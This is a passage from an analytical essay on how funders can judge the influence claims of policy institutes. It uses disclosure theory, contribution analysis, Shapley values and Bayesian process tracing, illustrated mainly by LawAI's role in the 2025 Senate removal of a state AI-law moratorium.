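The models also depend on a sceptical audience, and laboratory experiments suggest that audiences are often too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a partial disclosure,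 but receivers did not become more sceptical.

More institutes hide their evidence when a funder trusts silence too much. Suppose three quarters of institutes are able to disclose, and the funder values silence at 0.5, as though it carried no information. Every institute that could disclose evidence below 0.5 now withholds it, so the number hiding evidence rises from 25 to between 37 and 38 in 100. The true average for all silent institutes is 0.35, so the funder overvalues them by about 43%.

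Professional grantmakers may be more careful than participants in laboratory experiments. But they rarely get the feedback that Jin and colleagues found important, because the files that would show whether they had interpreted a silence correctly are private.

### Choosing the best cases

An organisation can also mislead without refusing to show anything, by picking its best examples. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only k of N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable. An organisation that includes three case studies from a year's work in its annual report can choose them the same way.

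*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this. Senders saw true but imperfect signals about a hidden value and could show a receiver at most one or at most three of them. They had either exactly as many signals as they could show, or ten, or fifty. The receiver tried to guess the value, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. In theory, the link between the value and the guess should eventually fall to zero as the number of signals grows, because a sender with enough of them can nearly always find favorable ones.

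As the pool grew, senders showed more favourable signals and receivers became warier, but receivers still guessed too high in every version. Their mistakes about concealed and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. A scrupulous minority of senders held back their best signals when the hidden value was low, which made messages more informative than the theory predicted. Receivers also had an easier task than donors reading an annual report, because they knew the size of the pool.

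### Twenty briefings

The size of the pool matters a lot when success can happen by luck. Suppose an institute gives 20 briefings in a year, each in favour of a different policy, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of adopting each policy anyway. Even with no influence, the institute can expect two apparent successes. The chance of having none is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 88 per cent. The chance of three or more is 32 per cent.

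An influential institute whose briefings double the chance of adoption to 20 per cent would have at least one success to report 99 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for this institute. The likelihood ratio of having a success story is therefore only about 1.13, which raises a 50 per cent belief that an institute is influential to 53 per cent. If the funder instead picked one of the 20 briefings at random and found that the government had adopted the policy, the ratio would be 2 and the belief would rise to 67 per cent. The same success is stronger evidence when the funder finds it at random than when the institute chooses to report it.

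Knowing the total number of attempts helps even more. Two successes out of 20 would lower belief in the institute's influence from 50 to about 32 per cent, while six would raise it to about 92 per cent. Readers cannot make this calculation for IAPS's two bills because its letter doesn't give the number of proposals it made. A log of every attempt would supply that number. Befani advises evaluators to be suspicious when all the evidence presented supports the claim, and to ask what might be missing.

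The 88 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which real briefings often are not. Suppose the 20 briefings cover four issues, five on each, and that the government either adopts all five policies on an issue or none. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one falls to 34 per cent. Any lucky successes would come in groups of five, which an annual report could present as a pattern. A new minister who likes regulation could similarly produce successes across all four issues at once.

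The 10 per cent chance may also be wrong. Institutes tend to brief officials on subjects where the government is already active, and officials may ask for a briefing because they have decided to do something. If the chance were 30 per cent, an institute with no influence could expect six successes in 20. For a specific proposal, such as an unusual threshold or an odd definition, the chance of a coincidence might be only 1 per cent. The chance of at least one coincidence in 20 would then be 18 per cent, so a single match would be much stronger evidence of influence.

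The same arithmetic applies to a funder's whole portfolio. If ten institutes without influence each give two briefings, and each briefing has the original 10 per cent chance of producing a reportable success, about two of the institutes will have a success to report. Those two will probably feel confident about applying for more money.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

Grossman assumes that buyer and seller have no long-term relationship, to give the seller the strongest motive to withhold information. But funders and institutes usually deal with each other for years. Smith's slides suggest that managers may disclose bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming. Similarly, if an institute reports a failed briefing, funders may more readily believe the successes it reports.

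A later disclosure can also reveal that someone had been withholding information. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describes managers who stay quiet until investors hear bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. If an institute produces a "confidential" memo after a rival claims credit for the same rule, a funder might ask whether the ministry has lifted its restriction or whether there ever was one. Real restrictions should cover some successes as well as failures, so an institute that, over several years, gets permission to publish every success and cites confidentiality for every failure deserves less trust.

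A long silence can be less suspicious than a short one, though. If three quarters of institutes are able to disclose, whether an institute can disclose never changes, its evidence varies independently from year to year, and the threshold stays at 1/3, then after one silent year there is a 50 per cent chance that an institute is hiding weak evidence. After three silent years the chance is only 10 per cent, because an institute that was free to disclose would have stayed silent only if its evidence was weak in all three years. Silence looks worse from an institute that published its evidence last year, because it has shown that it is free to do so, and an institute that anticipates this might never start publishing.

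Institutes that deal repeatedly with officials are under pressure to be discreet. Those with the closest government contacts probably have the most to lose by being open with funders, and some of them may also have the most influence.

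## Contribution analysis and its use on an AI policy claim

Even when an organisation shows a funder all its evidence, someone must still judge whether its work made a difference. Evaluators of policy work often use contribution analysis for this. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who initially worked with the federal auditor-general, developed it for programmes where experiments are impractical. *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2001) describes how to build a "credible contribution story", an account of how a programme helped to produce a result.

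### Mayne's method

Mayne lets an evaluator infer that a programme contributed to a result if four conditions hold:

1. There is a reasoned theory of change, meaning a stated chain of steps and assumptions by which the activity should lead to the result, and at least some of the key people accept it.
2. The organisation carried out the activities.
3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences and has either shown that they did not matter much or recognised their share.

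An institute can seem to meet the first three conditions by luck. Its memo may be sensible, reach the right official and arrive before the rule it recommends, even though the minister adopted the rule to keep an election promise. Only the search for other influences would reveal this.

Contribution analysis has six steps. The evaluator sets out the cause-and-effect question, develops a theory of change, including the risks to it, gathers existing evidence, assembles and criticises the contribution story, looks for more evidence where the story is weak, and revises the story. Mayne expected evaluators to repeat steps as they learned more.

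He also distinguished results by how much control an organisation has over them. An institute has direct control over whether it writes a memo. It has direct influence on the people it deals with, such as a Senate aide who reads the memo and repeats its argument. It has only indirect influence over the vote of a senator who has never heard of the institute.

A contribution analysis can stop at any of three levels. A minimalist analysis confirms that the organisation delivered its outputs and relies on the theory of change for the rest. Mayne gives the example of vaccination, where earlier programmes give good reason to think that people who have had the vaccine are immune. No such record exists for policy memos, so a minimalist analysis of one proves very little. An analysis of direct influence adds evidence that the people the organisation dealt with changed what they did, and that the organisation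 helped cause the change. An analysis of indirect influence follows the chain towards the final result and tests the main assumptions along the way.

BetterEvaluation's online guide *Contribution analysis* calls the combination of factors behind a result a "causal package". In later work, Mayne used this idea to define a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package that was sufficient for the result. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house if there is something flammable nearby and nobody puts the fire out. The short circuit is then a contributory cause, even if an arsonist would have burned the house down that night anyway. Research can likewise contribute to a decision that the government would have reached without it.

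### The moratorium and LawAI's claim

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July. LawAI writes in its annual report that it wrote commentary identifying significant problems with the proposal under the Senate's Byrd Rule, became a "go-to advisor" in June, and briefed congressional staff. It describes its memos as "widely circulated". It does not claim that the memos caused the removal, but a donor could easily get that impression.

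The Byrd Rule applies to reconciliation bills, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, explains that each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and not in a way that is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision with no budgetary effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears arguments from both parties and advises which provisions must be removed. In 2021 she advised against a minimum wage increase under the rule, and the Democratic majority accepted her advice.

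LawAI carried Weil's article on its website, and its own lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock followed it with several pieces in June. These are the main dates:

| Date in 2025 | In Congress | At LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | The House passes the bill with the moratorium | Weil argues that it breaks the Byrd Rule |
| 21 June | The parliamentarian clears a Senate version tied to broadband grants | |
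| Between 21 and 26 June | | A commentary warns that $42.45 billion in existing grants is at risk |
| 25 June | Senator Maria Cantwell gives the same warning; that night the parliamentarian asks for a rewrite | |
| 26 June | | A private memo sets out two Byrd Rule problems |
| 27 June | The parliamentarian clears the moratorium again, on a condition | |
| 29 June | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz release a compromise | A commentary that evening finds a flaw in it |
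| 30 June | More than 130 groups attack the compromise; Blackburn abandons it | LawAI publishes the private memo |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium | |

### Steps 1 and 2: the question and the theory of change

The claim that LawAI's memos "informed the fight" is too vague to test. The parliamentarian twice cleared the moratorium under the Byrd Rule, and senators then removed it by an ordinary amendment, which they could have passed whatever the rule required. These events rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which the parliamentarian struck out the moratorium because LawAI had shown that it broke the Byrd Rule.

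This leaves the two narrower questions of whether it is reasonable to conclude that LawAI contributed to the parliamentarian's request for a rewrite, and whether the same conclusion is reasonable for the Senate's vote.

Mayne would also ask whether an important contribution is plausible for an organisation of LawAI's size. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to a Senate Commerce Committee release about Cantwell's part in the fight, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. LawAI could hardly have added much to their political influence. But both the rewrite and the compromise depended on the meaning of a few clauses, and two lawyers who read quickly might well make a difference there.

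A theory of change for the rewrite would be that LawAI notices the draft puts existing grants at risk, opponents of the moratorium take the argument to the parliamentarian, she agrees, and Cruz has to change the text. This assumes that neither the opponents nor the parliamentarian had already found the problem on their own.

The theory of how LawAI influenced the vote has more steps. LawAI shows that the compromise fails to protect the laws Blackburn cares about, advocacy groups spread the argument, Blackburn hears it and withdraws, and other Republicans follow her. The main risk to this theory is that somebody else would have told her the same thing in time.

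### Step 3: the existing evidence

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for BEAD, a federal broadband programme, and said that only this money was at stake. Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*. Another clause in the draft let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted a small new grant could therefore lose its whole share of the $42.45 billion already set aside.

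Conservatives quickly took up this reading. On 26 June, Heritage Foundation researchers Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) quoted LawAI's commentary twice in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. This is good evidence of uptake, since they named their source and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

The private memo came too late to have prompted the rewrite. Cantwell told reporters on 26 June, the day LawAI drafted the memo, that the request for the rewrite had come "last night" (Axios, *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Arnold and Bullock themselves note in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) that the parliamentarian may already have spotted the funding problem. LawAI's earlier commentary is a better candidate, but the public version is dated only by month.

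Others made the same argument that week. Cantwell complained on 25 June that the new draft held $42 billion in grants "hostage". *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, covered the same clauses in more detail than LawAI had.

The memo's other argument was more distinctive. Arnold and Bullock thought that AI companies would be able to enforce the moratorium in court, either by suing a state or as a defence when a state sued them. They argued that such enforcement could not be a "term or condition" of a grant, because the companies were not parties to it. Neither the Heritage authors nor the Center for American Progress made this point. If it had appeared in the parliamentarian's advice, it would have been strong evidence that LawAI's work had reached her.

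On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had advised that the moratorium could stay as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Their account of the advice did not mention private lawsuits. The Center for American Progress thought the revised text dealt with nearly every funding problem it had raised, while LawAI maintained that neither of its two objections had been met. If LawAI was right, the parliamentarian cleared a text that still broke the rule.

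The evidence about the compromise is more favourable to LawAI. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect child-safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of recording artists. The text of 29 June shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted such laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9:55 that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI and so probably would not qualify. They based this partly on a comma, which suggested that the burden test applied to every law on the list of exemptions.

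The next day, a coalition of more than 130 groups made the same objection in a letter to the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the four groups at the top of the list of signatories, announced the letter in a press release. MacKenzie's release, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, referred readers to LawAI for further analysis. Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey also quoted LawAI's paragraph on the ELVIS Act in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, alongside statements from more than twenty other sources.

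Blackburn's change of mind "appears to have been sparked" by the coalition's letter, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. Cruz would not remove the burden test, and Blackburn walked away. The columnist does not explain how he knows this, but Blackburn said there were "problems with the language".

### Step 4: the story and its rivals

The story so far is that LawAI found a flaw within hours, advocates used its analysis, and a senator whose vote mattered changed sides over the same flaw. The weakest link is between LawAI and the letter. ARI knew of LawAI's analysis by the time it sent out its press release, but the groups may have found the problem themselves, since a lawyer at any of 130 organisations could have noticed a condition attached to the exemptions they cared about. The shared phrase "disproportionate burden" is not evidence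 of influence, because it comes from the bill.

LawAI's speed may still have mattered, because the Senate voted a little after 4 a.m. on 1 July, about 30 hours after LawAI published. If LawAI saved the coalition half a day of legal work, that could have been a real contribution, though it would have been trivial in a fight lasting months.

Several other accounts of the removal don't need LawAI at all:

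- **State officials.** A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against the moratorium, as Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported for the Associated Press. They objected to a federal ban on state laws as such, so better drafting would not have satisfied them.
- **Conservative activists.** Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of campaigning by conservatives who distrust big technology companies. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and said he had texted President Trump advising him to stay neutral.
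- **Child-safety groups and parents.** Encode AI (2025) and its partners had assembled more than 140 organisations by 28 June, before there was any compromise to analyse. A mother whose son had killed himself after using a chatbot also wrote to Congress.

The collapse of the compromise is a step in LawAI's theory of change, although Cruz encouraged the view that it is a rival explanation by saying that the moratorium could have "passed easily" had Blackburn kept to the deal. If LawAI's analysis helped to bring the deal down, it had its effect through the collapse, but if Blackburn withdrew because of governors or talk radio, LawAI contributed almost nothing.

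Some evidence suggests that she needed little persuading. Before the compromise, she had given the majority leader a letter asking him to remove the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senators Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly also signed it. She returned to that position when she dropped the deal.

The May article's apparent influence has an even stronger rival explanation. Weil argued in detail that the House text broke the Byrd Rule, and Cruz later rewrote it to tie the moratorium to federal money. But Cruz himself had said that the provision would "surely be challenged under the Byrd rule", as IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases* reported. RobertM reached the same conclusion as Weil after half a day's research, in the LessWrong post *Briefly analyzing the 10-year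 moratorium amendment*. The rewrite would almost certainly have happened without LawAI.

### Step 5: the private evidence that would settle the rest

Emails showing when LawAI sent its funding commentary to Senate staff would be the easiest evidence to get. If staff had the commentary before the evening of 25 June, it could have helped prompt the rewrite; otherwise, that part of the claim is false.

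The written arguments that each party gave the parliamentarian would be better still. An evaluator could check the Democrats' submission for LawAI's reasoning, especially the point about private lawsuits. These documents will be hard to obtain. When Axios asked about the review, Cruz's spokesperson declined to comment on "private consultations with the Parliamentarian", and the parliamentarian's office has good reason to protect both sides' confidentiality.

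For the compromise, an evaluator would want the drafts of the coalition's letter and the messages between its organisers on the night of 29 June. If an early draft lacked the burden argument and a later one included it after the organisers had shared a link to LawAI's commentary, that would show that LawAI supplied the argument. A draft that made the argument before 9:55 p.m. would rule this out. LawAI and ARI could probably find most of these records in an afternoon, and no security classification prevents them from releasing them.

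Only Blackburn's office can explain what changed her mind. Before mentioning LawAI, an evaluator should ask her staff what they read on 30 June, since people may politely agree when asked whether a particular paper helped.

A full contribution analysis needs a lot of this kind of evidence. BetterEvaluation describes one by Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde on whether two research centres had improved forest management in the Congo Basin. The evaluators mapped five ways the research could have had an effect, interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and did three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the certification criteria for timber companies. A dozen well-chosen interviews might be enough for the moratorium, because the decisive events took ten days.

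### Step 6: a revised claim

Based on the public record, LawAI could defend a claim like this: "In the last week of June 2025, opponents of the moratorium on the left and right used our legal analysis. Our reading of the compromise may have helped advocates persuade Senator Blackburn to abandon it." It could not defend the claim that its Byrd Rule memo got the moratorium removed.

In Mayne's terms, there is good evidence of uptake, some evidence of direct influence on advocates, and very little evidence of indirect influence on senators. His fourth condition is the main obstacle, because the other influences were large and nobody has shown how much they mattered. New evidence could strengthen or weaken the claim. If the drafts showed that the coalition copied LawAI's argument, and Blackburn's staff said the letter had decided the matter, LawAI would have a strong case that it was a contributory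 cause of the vote.

It would be a case about legal skill more than AI safety research. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post by an opponent of the moratorium who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, finds that those worries had essentially nothing to do with the opposition that defeated it. Senators heard instead about country singers, children and broadband. The vote kept states free to legislate on catastrophic risks, so a funder who supports LawAI to reduce those risks might still be pleased, but should not conclude that senators had come to share the concern.

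### Dividing the credit

Suppose the evidence became available and showed that LawAI found the flaw, ARI organised the letter, a third group got Blackburn to read it, and the moratorium would have survived if any one of them had not acted. Each group could then truthfully claim the whole outcome. If each spent $100,000, each could also tell its funders that it stopped the moratorium for that amount, although stopping it took $300,000 in total.

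Each of these claims is true on its own, but adding them together counts the same outcome three times. If a funder is deciding whether to pay for LawAI's part and is certain that the other two groups will do theirs, its $100,000 would buy the whole outcome. A funder paying for all three parts gets that one outcome for $300,000.

Suppose two groups had separately sent Blackburn's office the same analysis, and either copy would have been enough to defeat the moratorium. The outcome would then be overdetermined. Neither group made a counterfactual difference, because the other's copy would have been enough, but the moratorium would have survived if neither had sent the analysis. A funder who cut both groups' grants because separate evaluations found no effect from either would lose this kind of outcome.

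The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide joint gains in 1953 that avoids both problems. Imagine the groups arriving one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the credit goes to the group whose arrival brings about the outcome, and a group's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. With n groups, the value for group i is the sum, over every set S of other groups, of

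|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where |S| is the number of groups in S, and v is 1 if a set of groups is enough for the outcome and 0 if it is not.

When an outcome needs all three groups, the last to arrive gets the credit because it completes the set. Each group comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. When either of two groups is enough, the first to arrive gets the credit. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half. The shares always add up to one outcome.

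A mixture is closer to the real case. Suppose the moratorium falls if LawAI and the coalition both act, or if the governors act alone. The governors get the credit in four of the six orders, and LawAI and the coalition get it in one each.

| Who was needed | Counterfactual difference made by each | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | The whole outcome | 1/3 each |
| Either of two groups | None | 1/2 each |
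| LawAI and the coalition together, or the governors alone | None | Governors 2/3, LawAI 1/6, coalition 1/6 |

The shares depend heavily on who counts as a separate group. If the attorneys general could also have stopped the moratorium alone, and the evaluator counts them separately from the governors, LawAI's share drops from 1/6 to 1/12, even though its work is the same. Shapley values are a fair way to divide credit once the causes are known, but they can't identify those causes, because the evaluator must first know which combinations of groups would have been enough to stop the moratorium.

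Nobody knows which combinations would have been enough to remove the moratorium. Every Democrat favoured removal, so four Republicans had to join them. Obsolete names Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, in addition to Blackburn, Paul and Hawley, as Republicans who had expressed concerns. Susan Collins also supported the final amendment, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The opponents might have found four votes even if Blackburn had kept to her deal. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had also said she would oppose the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it, and the House had first passed it by a single vote.

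The 99 to 1 vote doesn't show whether Blackburn made a difference. The amendment would have passed without any one senator, but many Republicans joined only when the moratorium was already lost, and even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The margin measures how fast support collapsed after Blackburn left, but not how likely that collapse was before she did.

The outcome for which contributors would share credit is also smaller than it looked in July 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order through which he sought to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2025). By June 2026, advocacy groups were fighting a bill for a three-year freeze (Common Dreams, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026).

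### Criticisms of the method

An evaluator can complete all six steps of contribution analysis without estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Mayne argues that this question often has no useful answer when many factors are at work, and that managers can still learn whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference. BetterEvaluation acknowledges that the method is not suitable for establishing whether a programme caused an outcome, or how much of the outcome it caused.

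That is a fair reply to someone who demands an experiment, but "made a difference" is itself a counterfactual claim. An evaluator who cannot estimate what would have happened otherwise can at least describe it. LawAI's description might be, "Without our commentary, the coalition would probably have made the same argument, perhaps half a day later." A coalition member can easily dispute the claim once it is written out.

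The method also gives little guidance on how to weigh evidence. Mayne tells evaluators to find the strong and weak links in the chain, but gives no rule for deciding how much stronger a link becomes when, for instance, a senator's press release quotes an institute. He and Barbara Befani later worked on this problem by combining contribution analysis with process tracing, so that evaluators would assess their confidence in an impact instead of its size. Others have added numerical estimates of that confidence.

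Evaluators may also be tempted to tell a pleasing story. Hopkins (2021) explains how this happens in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, drawing on five evaluations of advocacy. By the time evaluators should be testing rival explanations, everyone is tired and drawn to the claims in the first draft, and there is rarely enough money to examine more than a handful of alternatives in depth. Witnesses may also be unavailable. In Germany, her team could not interview a member of parliament because coalition talks lasted throughout its data collection, so it had to soften its findings. At a 2019 conference, she asked an audience of evaluators whether any of them had carried out all the steps of contribution analysis in order, and nobody raised a hand.

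Hopkins recommends starting with the outcome and working backwards through everything that might have produced it, considering the client's work last. An evaluator who began with the 99–1 vote would consider Blackburn, the governors and Mike Davis long before LawAI. She also suggests that team members take turns as "bias detector" and challenge their colleagues. In the Congo Basin study, a steering group reviewed the working documents and a separate reviewer examined the evidence behind the main findings.

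The weakness in her advice is that a reasonable story can be wrong. She tells evaluators that they are looking for a reasonable, evidence-based story and not an objective "truth". LawAI wrote a memo on the Byrd Rule, and five days later the moratorium was gone. Anyone who knew only that would reasonably connect the two. They would need to know about the parliamentarian's two rulings to see that the connection doesn't hold.

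None of these remedies addresses the problem of hand-picked successes. As Hopkins explains, contribution analysis usually starts from an outcome that has already happened, and the client usually helps to choose it.

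## Process tracing and the weight of each piece of evidence

Contribution analysis requires strong evidence but provides no way to recognise it. Evaluators can fill that gap by using process tracing to look for the traces that each step in the explanation of a single event should have left. If a memo gave a ministry the design of a rule, someone at the ministry must have received the memo, read it and used its design in a draft. The evaluator asks what the people involved would have filed, written or said at each step.

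The evaluator must also ask whether the same evidence would exist if the idea had come from somewhere else. A meeting between the institute and the ministry is weak evidence that the memo had influence, because the meeting would be nearly as likely if it had none. Officials meet plenty of people whose advice they ignore.

### Four kinds of test

Political scientists sort evidence into four tests by how likely it is to appear if the impact claim is true (its sensitivity) and how likely it is to appear if the claim is false (its Type I error).

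A true claim will almost always pass a hoop test (high sensitivity), but a false claim may often pass too (high Type I error). For example, if the memo influenced the rule, it must have reached the ministry before officials settled on that rule. If it arrived afterwards, the claim of influence is almost certainly false. Arriving in time is only weak evidence of influence, because many other documents also did.

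A smoking gun is evidence that would rarely appear if the claim were false, though it may also be missing when the claim is true. If the memo contains an arithmetic mistake, the ministry's draft would hardly ever repeat it by chance. But a careful official might have corrected the mistake while copying everything else, so its absence from the draft only slightly weakens the claim.

A "straw in the wind" is evidence that is more likely to appear if the claim is true, but that neither confirms the claim nor rules it out. An official's email thanking the institute for a "very helpful" memo is usually this kind of evidence, because officials also send polite thanks for memos that didn't help them.

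A doubly decisive test has high sensitivity and a low Type I error rate, so its result either confirms the claim or rules it out. Checking the claim against a complete ministry log of where each clause came from would qualify, but an outside evaluator is unlikely to see such a log.

The same evidence can be a different kind of test depending on the claim. The repeated mistake is smoking-gun evidence that officials copied the memo's figures, but it is much weaker evidence that the memo persuaded them to regulate.

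### Turning evidence into a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move belief. Let p be the evaluator's belief in the claim before seeing the evidence, known as the prior, and let s be the sensitivity and f the Type I error. After finding the evidence, the evaluator's belief should be:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the evaluator looks for the evidence and does not find it, 1 − s replaces s and 1 − f replaces f.

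In Befani's example of a publication that may have influenced another organisation's strategy, the claim is a narrow one. It names the publication, the internal document that officials used it to produce, and the section of the strategy that resulted. Broad agreement in content is one of three pieces of evidence for it, which lead to these beliefs from a prior of 50 per cent:

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Type I error | Test | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
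|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree in content | 0.95 | 0.50 | Hoop | 66% | 9% |
| They share large amounts of identical text | 0.50 | 0.05 | Smoking gun | 91% | 34% |
| The organisation shared confidential drafts in advance | 0.70 | 0.15 | Straw in the wind | 82% | 26% |

Identical text would support the claim most strongly, and a lack of broad agreement would weaken it most. An evaluator who searched only for identical text could confirm the claim but would have little chance of refuting it. Finding or not finding shared drafts also changes confidence in the claim considerably, so evaluators should not ignore them even though Befani classes them as a straw in the wind.

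The Type I error depends on what other texts were in circulation. Befani's 0.05 for identical text assumes that two organisations would rarely write the same sentences unless one had used the other's work. But many groups may use the same wording because they signed the same letter or took a definition from the same law. If that raised the Type I error to 0.30, finding identical text would raise confidence in the claim of influence only to about 63 per cent.

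The result also depends on the prior. If ten organisations had sent similar publications and each was equally likely to be the source, the prior for any one of them would be 10 per cent. Finding identical text would then raise the probability to 53 per cent, using Befani's original values, instead of 91 per cent.

Evaluators who are uncomfortable giving exact values can use verbal descriptions that Befani matches to ranges. If an evaluator is "highly confident" that the identical text would not exist without influence, the Type I error is between 0.05 and 0.15. The resulting belief in influence is between 77 and 91 per cent, a range that reflects the evaluator's uncertainty better than a single figure would.

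Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce had earlier developed a version of the method, called contribution tracing, and applied it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In 2011 Oxfam and Ghanaian groups published a report arguing that the national health insurance scheme covered far fewer people than its managers said. The managers later changed how they counted members, and the official figure fell sharply. This change is easier to trace than a shift in a government's general attitude to health care, because it has a date and only a few people could have made it. An evaluator would still need to check whether the managers had started revising the figure before the report appeared.

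### Evidence that overlaps

If Befani's three pieces of evidence were independent, an evaluator who found all of them could multiply their sensitivities and multiply their Type I errors. The combined sensitivity would be 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 0.33, and the combined Type I error 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.004. Belief would rise from 50 to almost 99 per cent. Befani gives this result only as an illustration, because the pieces depend on one another.

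Two documents that share whole paragraphs will nearly always agree in content, whether or not one influenced the other. So once an evaluator has found the identical text, the broad agreement adds almost no further evidence of influence. Counting it as separate evidence would nearly double the odds in favour of the claim.

Officials who received the shared drafts may have sent comments back, and some sentences in the finished publication may be theirs. The identical text would then be a sign that the officials influenced the publication.

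Suppose that once the evaluator knows about the drafts, the identical text has a sensitivity of 0.55 and a Type I error of 0.20. The likelihood ratios are then 4.7 (0.70/0.15) for the drafts, 2.75 for the text and 1 for the broad agreement. Multiplying these gives a belief of 93 per cent instead of 99, which raises the chance that the claim is false from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 14.

This is the correct way to combine evidence that overlaps, but Befani has found it mostly impractical in real evaluations. People's estimates tend to change with the order in which they consider the evidence, though the order shouldn't affect the result. It is easier to treat all the overlapping evidence as one piece, with a single sensitivity and a single Type I error. She cites IIED's evaluation of whether the Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group had influenced national policy as an example. The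 drawback is that a single pair of numbers doesn't show how the evaluators thought the pieces fitted together.

Weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. In another of Befani's examples, each piece has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a Type I error of 0.40, so one piece raises belief only from 50 to 60 per cent. Six raise it to 92 per cent, and ten to more than 98 per cent. If six officials who had never discussed the memo each remembered using it, their accounts would be evidence of this kind.

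If six members of one team had agreed on their account beforehand, their testimony would be closer to that of a single witness. Befani points out that people may coordinate more when a claim is false. Staff who want to demonstrate an influence that never existed have more reason to agree on a story than staff who are describing something that happened.

Evaluators often call conflicting evidence "mixed" and stop there. Suppose the documents share identical text but do not broadly agree, perhaps because officials copied some definitions and rejected the recommendations. With the values in the table, the two findings cancel out and belief stays at 50 per cent. When Befani changes the values slightly, to 0.30 and 0.10 for the text and 0.97 and 0.40 for the agreement, belief falls to 13 per cent. "Mixed" evidence can therefore point clearly one way, but the result can depend heavily on small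 differences in judgement.

### LawAI's comments on the California report

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and asked three experts to prepare a report on how the state should govern the technology. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June.

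On 8 April, LawAI published three sets of comments, all with titles beginning *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote about whistleblower protection, Weil and Arnold (2025) about liability and insurance, and Arnold and Bernardo (2025) about which AI models a law should cover.

In its annual report, LawAI writes that it "recommended substantive changes" and was "satisfied with the content of the final report". It does not claim that the working group made the changes, but a reader could easily think so. In April, Bullock and Arnold had offered recommendations to help the working group's report "more effectively inform California policy going forward", and LawAI's annual report uses the same phrase to describe the final version.

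The comments contain twelve numbered requests. LawAI quoted several of the draft's sentences, and the working group listed its main changes, so it is possible to check what happened to most of them:

| What LawAI asked for | What is in the final report |
|---|---|
| Avoid suggesting that whistleblowers need protection only when a company breaks its own policies | The reference to violating company policies remains |
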